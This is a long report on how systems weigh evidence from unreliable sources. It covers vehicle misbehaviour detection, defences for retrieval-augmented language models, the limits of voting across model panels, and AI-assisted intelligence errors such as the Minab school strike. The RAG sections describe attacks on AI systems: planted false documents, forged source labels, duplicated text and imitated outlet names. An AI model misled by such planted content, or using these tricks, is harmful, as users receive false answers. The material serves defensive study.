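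A *plausibility check* compares a message with physical limits. A car whose reported position moves 15 metres in a tenth of a second would have to be travelling at 540 km/h. A *consistency check* compares the message with other information, such as the car's earlier messages or another car's camera. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection; Release 2* (2020) covers possible checks for messages about a car's own movements and about objects it has detected.

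Passing a plausibility check is only weak evidence that a message is correct, because an attacker can invent a car that drives normally. Failing one is strong evidence against the message. Subjective logic can express this difference. Suppose a message passes checks on its speed, acceleration and direction, and each check gives the opinion (0.30, 0, 0.70) that the message is correct. A camera then shows an empty road where the car should be, which gives (0, 0.80, 0.20). If a program adds all the evidence, the probability that the message is correct is 28 per cent. But the first three checks all use data that the sender supplied, so it is safer to average them and count them as one, which lowers the probability to 17 per cent.

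*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) uses subjective logic to compare reports from several vehicles. It gives the example of a roadside sensor that describes a gap in traffic very precisely but has missed a car in it. An approaching vehicle that relied on the sensor could crash, even though the stated margin of error was small.

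In their system, vehicles that receive conflicting reports alert a *broker*, a central program that the network operator runs. The broker gives less weight to reports that are older or come from less trusted sources, then groups reports that agree. It takes the largest group as the reference and reduces trust in any vehicle whose report differs too much from it. The broker also knows the real identity behind each vehicle's changing pseudonyms, so one attacker cannot pose as several cars. If two equal groups contradict each other, it can consult *hidden observers*, which are trusted vehicles or sensors that normally listen without transmitting.

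The researchers simulated a junction where two cars colluded to discredit an honest roadside sensor by misreporting the position of one of them. The colluding cars did not know that a third car was approaching behind an obstruction. With suitable settings, the broker identified both colluders about 70 per cent of the time and at least one of them 80 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded in 5.7 to 11.7 per cent of cases. In another test, a badly calibrated roadside sensor corrected itself almost perfectly using the other sensors' reports.

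Müller and colleagues then simulated all the traffic in Cologne, with 10 per cent of vehicles misbehaving. When honest vehicles were wrong in 10 per cent of their reports, each check caught about 45 per cent of misbehaviour and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of honest behaviour. For a rough calculation, the researchers assumed that the broker excludes a vehicle after three alarms in a batch of three reports and restores its trust after each batch. After 45 reports, it would have excluded 76.1 per cent of misbehaving vehicles and 1.49 per cent of honest ones. (The printed formula uses the false-alarm rate for both groups, but the first result fits the 45 per cent detection rate.)

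Among 1,000 vehicles, that would mean excluding 76 misbehaving vehicles and 13 honest ones. The number of honest vehicles excluded would keep growing. On the same assumptions, an honest vehicle would have a 63 per cent chance of exclusion after 3,000 reports, or 50 minutes at one report a second. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a car with a misaligned sensor would set off three alarms in a row far more often than independent errors would. An exclusion rule for real traffic would need a way to readmit vehicles.

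### European trials and standards

The EU-funded project CONNECT, which began in 2022, built a framework that scores trust in connected vehicles. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the framework uses subjective logic and evidence collected while the vehicles' systems are running. IRT SystemX's *CONNECT* describes a use case on misbehaviour in shared sensor data. ICCS, one of the participants, reported that the project's final event, held online on 22 September 2025, included applications to junctions, slow traffic and cars that adjust their speed together. The live demonstrations covered the framework's cryptography, so they provide little evidence of how well the scores work on the road. The CCAM Partnership, a European body for connected and automated driving, says the project released the framework as open-source software, which should make independent tests easier.

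Standards bodies have concentrated on how to report misbehaviour. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) specifies how vehicles and roadside stations send reports to a central Misbehaviour Authority, which collects reports from many stations before deciding how to respond. The standard also gives examples of detection methods. The EU has deferred its requirements for the reporting system to a later version of its certificate policy. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) provides a similar report format for V2X, or communication between vehicles and their surroundings.

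The response to misbehaviour should depend on its cause. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), an industry white paper, calls for fair and proportionate remedies, which range from software updates to control of a vehicle's certificates. A car with a faulty sensor needs a repair, while a hijacked car may need its certificate revoked at once.

### One obstacle and three cars

Suppose a delivery van is approaching a junction at 50 km/h and has no view into it yet. Car A reports an obstacle 40 metres ahead of the van. Cars B and C should both be able to detect it, but they report nothing there.

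The van's program can use a simplified version of the MATE update. Each car starts with α = 9 and β = 1, a trust of 0.90. The obstacle starts with 1 and 1, a trust of 0.50. If a car sees the obstacle, v is the trust in that car. If it should see the obstacle but does not, v is one minus that trust. With full confidence in each comparison, the first reading gives:

α = 1 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1
β = 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.9

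Trust in the obstacle falls to 0.42. The program then scores the cars, using v = 0.42 for A and v = 0.58 for B and C:

| | Start | After one reading | After ten readings (one second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Car A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Cars B and C | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

All three cars lose trust because the program cannot determine which of them is wrong. If low values counted triple, A would fall to 0.77 after a single reading. In real traffic, the cars would also agree about other objects, which would support their scores.

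The score of 0.38 is less certain than it looks. After ten readings each from cars A, B and C, the formula counts 30 separate observations of the obstacle, and the uncertainty in the corresponding opinion falls from 0.40 to 0.06. But the cars hardly move in the second it takes to collect these readings, so most of them repeat each car's first. The program should count each car's ten readings as only slightly more than one observation.

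The van should slow down even though the obstacle is probably not there. If a collision would be 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, slowing is worthwhile whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the van in 32 metres, so it can collect more readings for about 0.6 seconds before it must start braking. Firm braking would stop it in 16 metres, so it could wait 1.7 seconds. The van should therefore begin to brake gently within the first half-second and brake harder only if its own sensors or another independent source confirm the obstacle. An immediate emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision and would let anyone halt traffic with one false message.

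### Blocked views, shared maps and outvoted witnesses

The calculation depends on whether B and C can really see the obstacle. If a parked lorry blocks one of them, that car provides no evidence:

| Cars with a clear view, besides A | Trust in the obstacle after one reading |
|---|---|
| B and C | 0.42 |
| Only one of them | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.63 |

If the program has no information about the lorry, it will treat a blocked view as evidence against A. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems assume a circular or cone-shaped view and ignore moving obstructions. A better method uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and takes the farthest return in each direction as the limit of the sensor's view.

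Attackers can exploit this method too. The researchers inserted up to 150 false laser points, far fewer than earlier attacks had inserted, and made the estimated view extend into areas the car could not see. Missing an object behind a wall could then wrongly count against a car that was reporting accurately. A neural network trained on such attacks resisted them better. Attacks that were not in its training data made its estimates more uncertain, which can serve as a warning. Programs should treat a missed detection as weak evidence when the estimate of the car's view is uncertain.

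Overlapping views do not help when the observers share a fault. Suppose B and C use a map that shows a solid wall where builders have since opened an exit. Their software dismisses anything detected there as part of the wall, so neither reports a lorry coming out. Car A has a newer map and reports it. Two cars now contradict A, but both errors come from the same outdated map. If the program groups cars by map version and counts B and C as one source, trust in the obstacle returns to 0.50. Cars with the same detection software may need grouping for the same reason.

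An honest minority may also have the better view. A camera high in a lorry may show a child between parked cars whom several lower cameras miss. Müller and colleagues' broker would choose the larger group's view, since it selects the reference by the number of vehicles. *A Composite Trust Model and its Application to Collaborative Distributed Information Fusion* (Matei, Baras and Jiang, 2009) describes an earlier system with a similar weakness. In its simulation, one of seven sensors sent false estimates to all the others. The program gave less trust to estimates far from the rest and ignored those below a threshold. It recovered from the attack after some early errors, but the same rule would ignore a single accurate sensor among six faulty ones.

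Weighting each report by the quality of the view would help the lorry, as would a hidden observer on the other side of the street. The program can also treat lost trust as provisional until the van reaches the junction and its own cameras show what is there. If the obstacle were a fallen crate, the program would then restore A's score, but if it were a dog, it might have run off by then, and A's honest report would look false.

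## Language models that answer from retrieved documents

Web pages don't have overlapping views as cameras at a junction do, so a program that reads them needs another reason to believe one page over another. This problem now affects many AI assistants, because they look up documents before they answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection for text relevant to the question. It passes the best matches, often five or ten documents, to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The model can then use facts that are newer than its training data or missing from it.

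The retriever usually turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then ranks the documents by how close they are to the question, regardless of who wrote them. If someone asks whether a bridge is passable, a post that says "the bridge is passable" may rank above the highway authority's closure order, which consists mostly of road numbers and dates.

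An attacker can exploit this by *planting* documents, which means writing false text that closely matches a likely question and putting it where the retriever will find it. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With ordinary RAG, the model Llama 3 8B answered 49.9 per cent of the questions correctly. One planted document per question reduced that to 19.3 per cent.

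A RAG system can account for the reliability of its sources at three points. It can rank reliable documents higher, so that they are more likely to reach the model. It can tell the model how reliable each document is and let the model take that into account. Or it can get a separate answer from each source and take a vote weighted by reliability.

### A weighted vote over sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use a vote. Their system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has the language model write one answer per source. A source might be a news site, a social-media account or a single politician. The program then follows these steps:

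1. If a source's documents do not support the answer, replace it with "I don't know".
2. Group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Add up the weights of the sources behind each group, and choose the group with the largest total.

The weights come from a form of truth discovery that starts with an equal-weight vote on a set of fact-checking questions. An "I don't know" does not count against a source. The program converts a source's estimated reliability, w, into a weight:

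weight = N × w − 1

where N is the number of sources, which stands in for the number of possible answers. A source that picked one of N answers at random would be right one time in N, so it gets a weight of zero.

One test question asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three of the six sources had no answer. The other three gave these:

| Answer | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Weight |
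|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 11/2018 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2017 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 4.34 |

A head count chooses 2018. The weighted vote correctly chooses 2017, by 4.34 to 1.48.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources built from three sets of general-knowledge questions. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate the sources' reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. RA-RAG consistently beat ordinary RAG and an unweighted vote. In a harder test, each of nine sources was right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The unweighted vote's accuracy fell sharply once more than four sources were of the less reliable kind, while RA-RAG's fell much less.

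Asking the model for an answer from every source requires it to process a lot of text. RA-RAG therefore starts with the most reliable source, continues in order of reliability, and stops once it has found four that can answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the amount of text processed per question by 99 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News:

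| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| Breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

These are good estimates, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so somebody had already investigated them. Hwang and colleagues say that specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare, remain difficult.

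RA-RAG is designed for sources that are unreliable at a fairly steady rate. It calculates source weights in advance, so if a hacker takes over a reputable account, the account keeps its high weight until the next update. Like other truth discovery methods, RA-RAG can also give high weights to a majority of sources that share the same errors, and it has no step for detecting whether sources copy each other.

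### Ranking by type of source

A simpler approach is to decide beforehand how much to trust each type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply similarity by a fixed value, called a *reliability prior*:

score = similarity × prior

They set the priors by judgement: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In the bridge example, a post with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.36, and a closure order with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.54.

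The test collection contained 120 health documents, ten of them planted. For each of ten questions, the program took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents among the five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source, so the improvement does not show that the documents were more accurate. The study did not test a language model's answers.

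Reranking had a much weaker effect on planted documents, reducing their average number in the top five only from 1.6 to 1.4 per question. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. In those two cases, the reranking may have pushed down harmless blogs and posts and made room for planted documents. The test used only ten questions, and the researchers call the results exploratory.

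Even this small benefit depends on the system being able to recognise bad documents by their type. All ten planted documents were correctly labelled as user posts or AI-generated text. A forged "peer-reviewed" label would more than triple the score of an AI-generated document, and the researchers found that planted documents with false labels were harder to suppress. A false page on a hacked government site would not need a forged label, because it would be correctly labelled as a government page. Removing the label from AI-generated text would raise its prior from 0.30 to 0.35.

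### Scoring facts instead of authors

ReliableRAG, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, ignores labels and examines what the documents state. A language model first breaks each document into *triples*, which are short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck – creation year – 1934". A second model, the evaluator, rates the credibility of each triple from 0 to 10, using its own knowledge. The program combines the two measures:

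reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

ReliableRAG then builds a chain of reliable triples that leads to the answer. In one example, the question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, became a mascot through a handshake deal between a University of Oregon official and Walt Disney. A planted document falsely names Mickey Mouse. ReliableRAG links a triple about the deal to the one about Donald Duck's creation and gives the right answer.

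Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. In the "ideal" setting, they gave every Wikipedia document a credibility of 10 and every planted one a credibility of 1, so the system knew which documents were false. In the other setting, the evaluator had to work this out. These are the percentages of HotPotQA questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, with one planted document per question:

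| Method | Ideal scores | Evaluator's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model each document's score | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| Also remove documents with low scores | – | 38.6 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on the triples | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, passing on the documents behind them | 55.1 | 32.3 |

With ideal scores, simply telling the model which document to distrust undid nearly all the damage. With the evaluator's scores, ReliableRAG beat removing suspicious documents by less than two points, and by about four and six points on the other two sets. Passing on whole documents went from the best method to the worst, probably because misjudging one triple lets in the rest of a planted document.

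The evaluator was also better at judging documents than triples. Given one document from Wikipedia and one planted document, it would rank the Wikipedia document higher about 86 per cent of the time. For triples from the two sources, the figure was only 67 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent in both cases. The gap may be partly because planted documents also contain true statements. In a simplified version of the system, replacing the evaluator with a stronger model raised the share of correct answers from 34.4 to 41.3 per cent, so better models should help.

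The assumed attacker adds false but relevant documents to an otherwise sound collection, and gains nothing by forging labels. But Hwang and colleagues object to judging documents by a model's internal knowledge, because people use RAG for facts the model lacks, such as whether a bridge closed this morning. The test may also overstate or understate the method's performance, since the same model, GLM-4-Flash, wrote the planted documents and scored them.

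### Spreading trust from one document to another

People who use a RAG system sometimes notice that an answer is wrong, and the system can trace the error to a document. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend such judgements to documents that nobody has checked. Their system, TrustPropRAG, puts a supporting link between documents that agree or come from the same source, and a conflicting link between documents that contradict each other. It then chooses a trust score t, between 0 and 1, for every document so as to minimise the sum of three penalties:

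- for each supporting link, c × (t₁ − t₂)²
- for each conflicting link, c × (t₁ + t₂ − 1)²
- for each document that a person has judged, (t − mark)²

Here c is the program's confidence in the link, and the mark is close to 1 for "reliable" and close to 0 for "unreliable". Supporting links make the scores of the linked documents more similar. Conflicting links make the program less likely to treat both documents as reliable.

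Suppose three documents come from one website, so supporting links join all three. People mark two of them 1 and the third 0. With full confidence in the links, the penalties are smallest when the first two score 0.75 and the third scores 0.50. If the third mark was a mistake, the links have partly corrected it. But if the mark was correct because a hacker planted the third document, the links have raised the false document's score and lowered the scores of two good ones. If nobody had marked the planted document, it would score 1.

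TrustPropRAG ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity and also shows the trust scores to the model. Li and Chen tested it on 300 questions from each of three sets, with planted documents for half the questions and simulated human judgements on 30 per cent of all documents. Depending on the question set and the retriever, it answered 3 to 11 percentage points more questions correctly than the best rival method. A further test on two of the sets, using GPT-4o-mini, separated the causes:

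| Method | Correct answers | Factual documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Human judgements, without spreading them | 36% | 62% |
| Spread through agreement and contradiction only | 44% | 79% |
| Spread through shared sources as well | 49% | 92% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Those two question sets do not record where documents came from, so the researchers invented sources and put factual documents in some and planted documents in others. Because no source contained both, one judgement could reveal the quality of a whole source. The third row does not have this problem and still shows a clear benefit from spreading the judgements.

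The method needs fewer judgements than the main test used. Most of the improvement on one set came from judgements on the first 10 per cent of documents, and the system did better with judgements that were 40 per cent wrong than with no judgements. The method's threat model includes an attacker who adds fluent documents that contradict the facts, but it assumes that some honest people will judge a sample and that their errors are random. An attacker who submitted many false judgements could use the same method to spread trust to planted documents.

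### Whether models heed the source themselves

These methods would be less necessary if language models already gave poor sources less weight. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, places and products, with each table attributed to an invented source. They measured how far the attribution changed the probability of each answer. In general, the models gave more weight to government sources than to newspapers, and more to newspapers than to private individuals and social-media users. They also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

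Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set one government source against social media in three ways:

| How the social-media claim appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above a single copy | 6.2 |
| One account, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 |

The models responded strongly to an extra copy of a text, even though a copy adds no evidence. They responded only slightly to an extra account, which may add some evidence. An attacker could therefore gain influence by getting the same text into the retrieved documents twice.

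Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent. A RAG system can also remove exact copies before the model reads them, although reworded copies are harder to find.

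The models in this study had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so models that reason first may behave differently. The researchers used tables to keep writing style from affecting the results. Earlier studies they cite found that models tend to favour passages that closely match the question, agree with what the models learned in training, or come from another language model, none of which shows that a passage is true.

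Real names also strongly influence models' choices. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, partly on news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose among articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. When the researchers swapped only the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would choose an article with a right-leaning perspective if it carried one of those outlets' names. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

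Some of these preferences are sensible, because trust in a source should depend on the subject. When the models compared research papers, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time if the subject was health, but only 19 per cent if it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the label was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 per cent of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in 53 per cent when the label gave its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this by imitating trusted names.

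Asking a model to judge how far its retrieved documents can be trusted may do little to improve its answers. In a small experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model did this before revising its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Several models as witnesses

Another common precaution is to ask several models and accept the majority answer. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42 per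 cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but become less useful as checks on one another. A model that grades another's work also tends to accept errors it makes itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

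Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.391 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, which gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

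On that test, the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other tests, the panel did worse than its best member. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models would have been right almost every time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

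Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, and they agree on an answer. If their errors were independent, that answer would be right with a probability of 98 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, and they choose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the probability is 92 per cent. The chance that the shared answer is wrong is then 8 per cent, four times the 2 per cent that a relying party would expect if it assumed independent errors.

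*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to tell which model was right.

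*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. If such questions make up a share β of the total, the method's accuracy can be at most 1 − β. Among 67 models, β was near zero on multiple-choice tests but higher on open-ended mathematics and programming. This is partly because a large group of models will seldom all miss the right answer when there are only a few options.

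Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse panels of models with other panels of similar ability, and the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. On that test they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. They avoided errors mainly by failing to agree, which still helps a user who can then look for better evidence.

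In a RAG system, comparing the answers of several models that read the same documents can reveal that one model misread a document, but the extra models add no evidence beyond those documents. If a planted document misleads one model, it may well mislead the others. RA-RAG consults separate sources but uses one model to read them all, so a mistake that the model makes repeatedly can appear in several sources' votes. Using different models for different sources would reduce that risk, but only to the extent that the models make different errors.

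## AI-assisted intelligence analysis

Analysts in the US military and intelligence agencies use language models on their own files, including classified reports and public documents. The models can misread these files in the same ways as any RAG system, but commanders may use armed force based on the answers. Two incidents from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 help to distinguish AI errors from errors in how people store and check intelligence.

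### What the software does

Osiris, an early system from the CIA, writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material, and analysts can question its chatbot for more detail. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, compared such systems to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

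The best-known military system is the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. It combines intelligence and command information and helps staff find and choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The old model's record of errors is a poor guide to how far the new one can be trusted.

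Each task that analysts give to a model has its own typical errors:

| Task | Typical error | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Drops a caveat, such as that the informant heard the story from someone else | Read the original report |
| Translating | Picks the wrong sense of an ambiguous word | Ask someone who reads the language |
| Matching reports | Merges two people with the same name, or counts one event twice | Compare the details and origin of each report |
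| Identifying an object or cargo | Gives a more specific answer than the evidence supports | Have a specialist look at the image or document |
| Proposing targets | Relies on an old record of what a site is | Look at recent images and lists of civilian sites |

Most of the evidence of benefit concerns speed. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that AI tools can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to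 match the targeting staff of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

None of these figures shows how many of the targets the staff had identified correctly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers recognised a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so setting a trust value for Maven today would require new counts.

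### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an incident from the previous spring. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises what CNN's sources said happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
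2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept the ship.
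5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The officials then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering that AI had generated the report.

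The whole account depends on CNN's four anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the story, but that does not corroborate it. The four sources did not all describe the same things. Two said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. The much-quoted remark that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" came from one person. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

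If the account is right, the chatbot first misread a manifest, which is an error analysts should expect from a chatbot. The more serious failure came when the analyst put the chatbot's conclusion into a format that commanders associate with reliable intelligence, which hid the fact that the claim was an inference from a list of goods. Someone caught the error by asking where the claim came from, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

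### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though some other counts are lower. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk missile. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the US then opened a formal investigation.

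AP News (2026) reported that, at the beginning of July, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings. Trump has said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces may have led to the strike. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, one cause of the strike was that US records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported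 that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, another cause was that senior commanders approved the strikes despite warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were repeated and included requests to verify the old intelligence again.

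These accounts are compatible. The commanders never received the 2019 note, but they did not need it to know the record was old, and they could have ordered a new look at the site. US doctrine includes an optional step called *target vetting*, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

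Many people suspected AI because of Maven's part in the campaign. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike, and that former officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, also attributes the error to outdated records kept by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Either Maven or a person may have put the school on a list, and either could have taken the same wrong entry from the database. The failures that officials have described could therefore have happened without an error by AI.

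The military was also slow to learn from the strike. Analysts usually review all the relevant images and other intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered this review. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that the failures went back years. However, until somebody records the outcome, neither people nor programs can use it to correct how much they trust the database.

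### What trust weighting would have changed

A program that weighted the false ship report by its source would have made it more convincing, because it would have used the record of Special Operations Command. If 95 per cent of the command's past reports had been right, the program would have given this one a trust of 0.95, even though that record came from analysts' own work and this claim came from a chatbot.

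Labelling the report as a chatbot's inference and measuring the chatbot's errors could have helped. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and the chatbot flags 95 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the rest. Among a million ships, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999. A flagged ship would have less than a 1 per cent chance of carrying the components.

If intercepted messages had already raised the chance for this ship to one in ten, the same flag would raise it to 91 per cent. That calculation works only if the chatbot did not use the same messages, because otherwise the analyst would be counting them twice. CNN's sources say that the chatbot drew on signals intelligence, so an analyst would have needed to know which items it had used.

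The false report could also have led to circular reporting. Once it was in a database, another analyst's chatbot might have retrieved it and repeated its claim in a second report.

In Minab, a trust value for the 2019 analyst would not have helped, because the note never reached the database. A program could still have lowered the trust value of the old entry as it aged. If 1 per cent of listed sites change their use each year, the chance that an entry is still right after seven years is 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent, so about 68 of every 1,000 entries of that age would be wrong. The real rate would depend on the place, but even a rate of 1 per cent would be a strong reason to check the entry again before a strike.

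But a lower trust value would have been just one more warning, and the sources say that commanders had already overridden several. A rule that blocks approval until someone has looked at a recent image would have been more useful. If the note had reached the database, it should have replaced the older entry rather than being averaged with it, because the site had changed.

### US rules on sources and judgements

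Two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, both issued in January 2015, set the general standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives and distinguish intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires analysts to cite the reports they used, so that readers can find them, and to describe what affects the quality of those sources.

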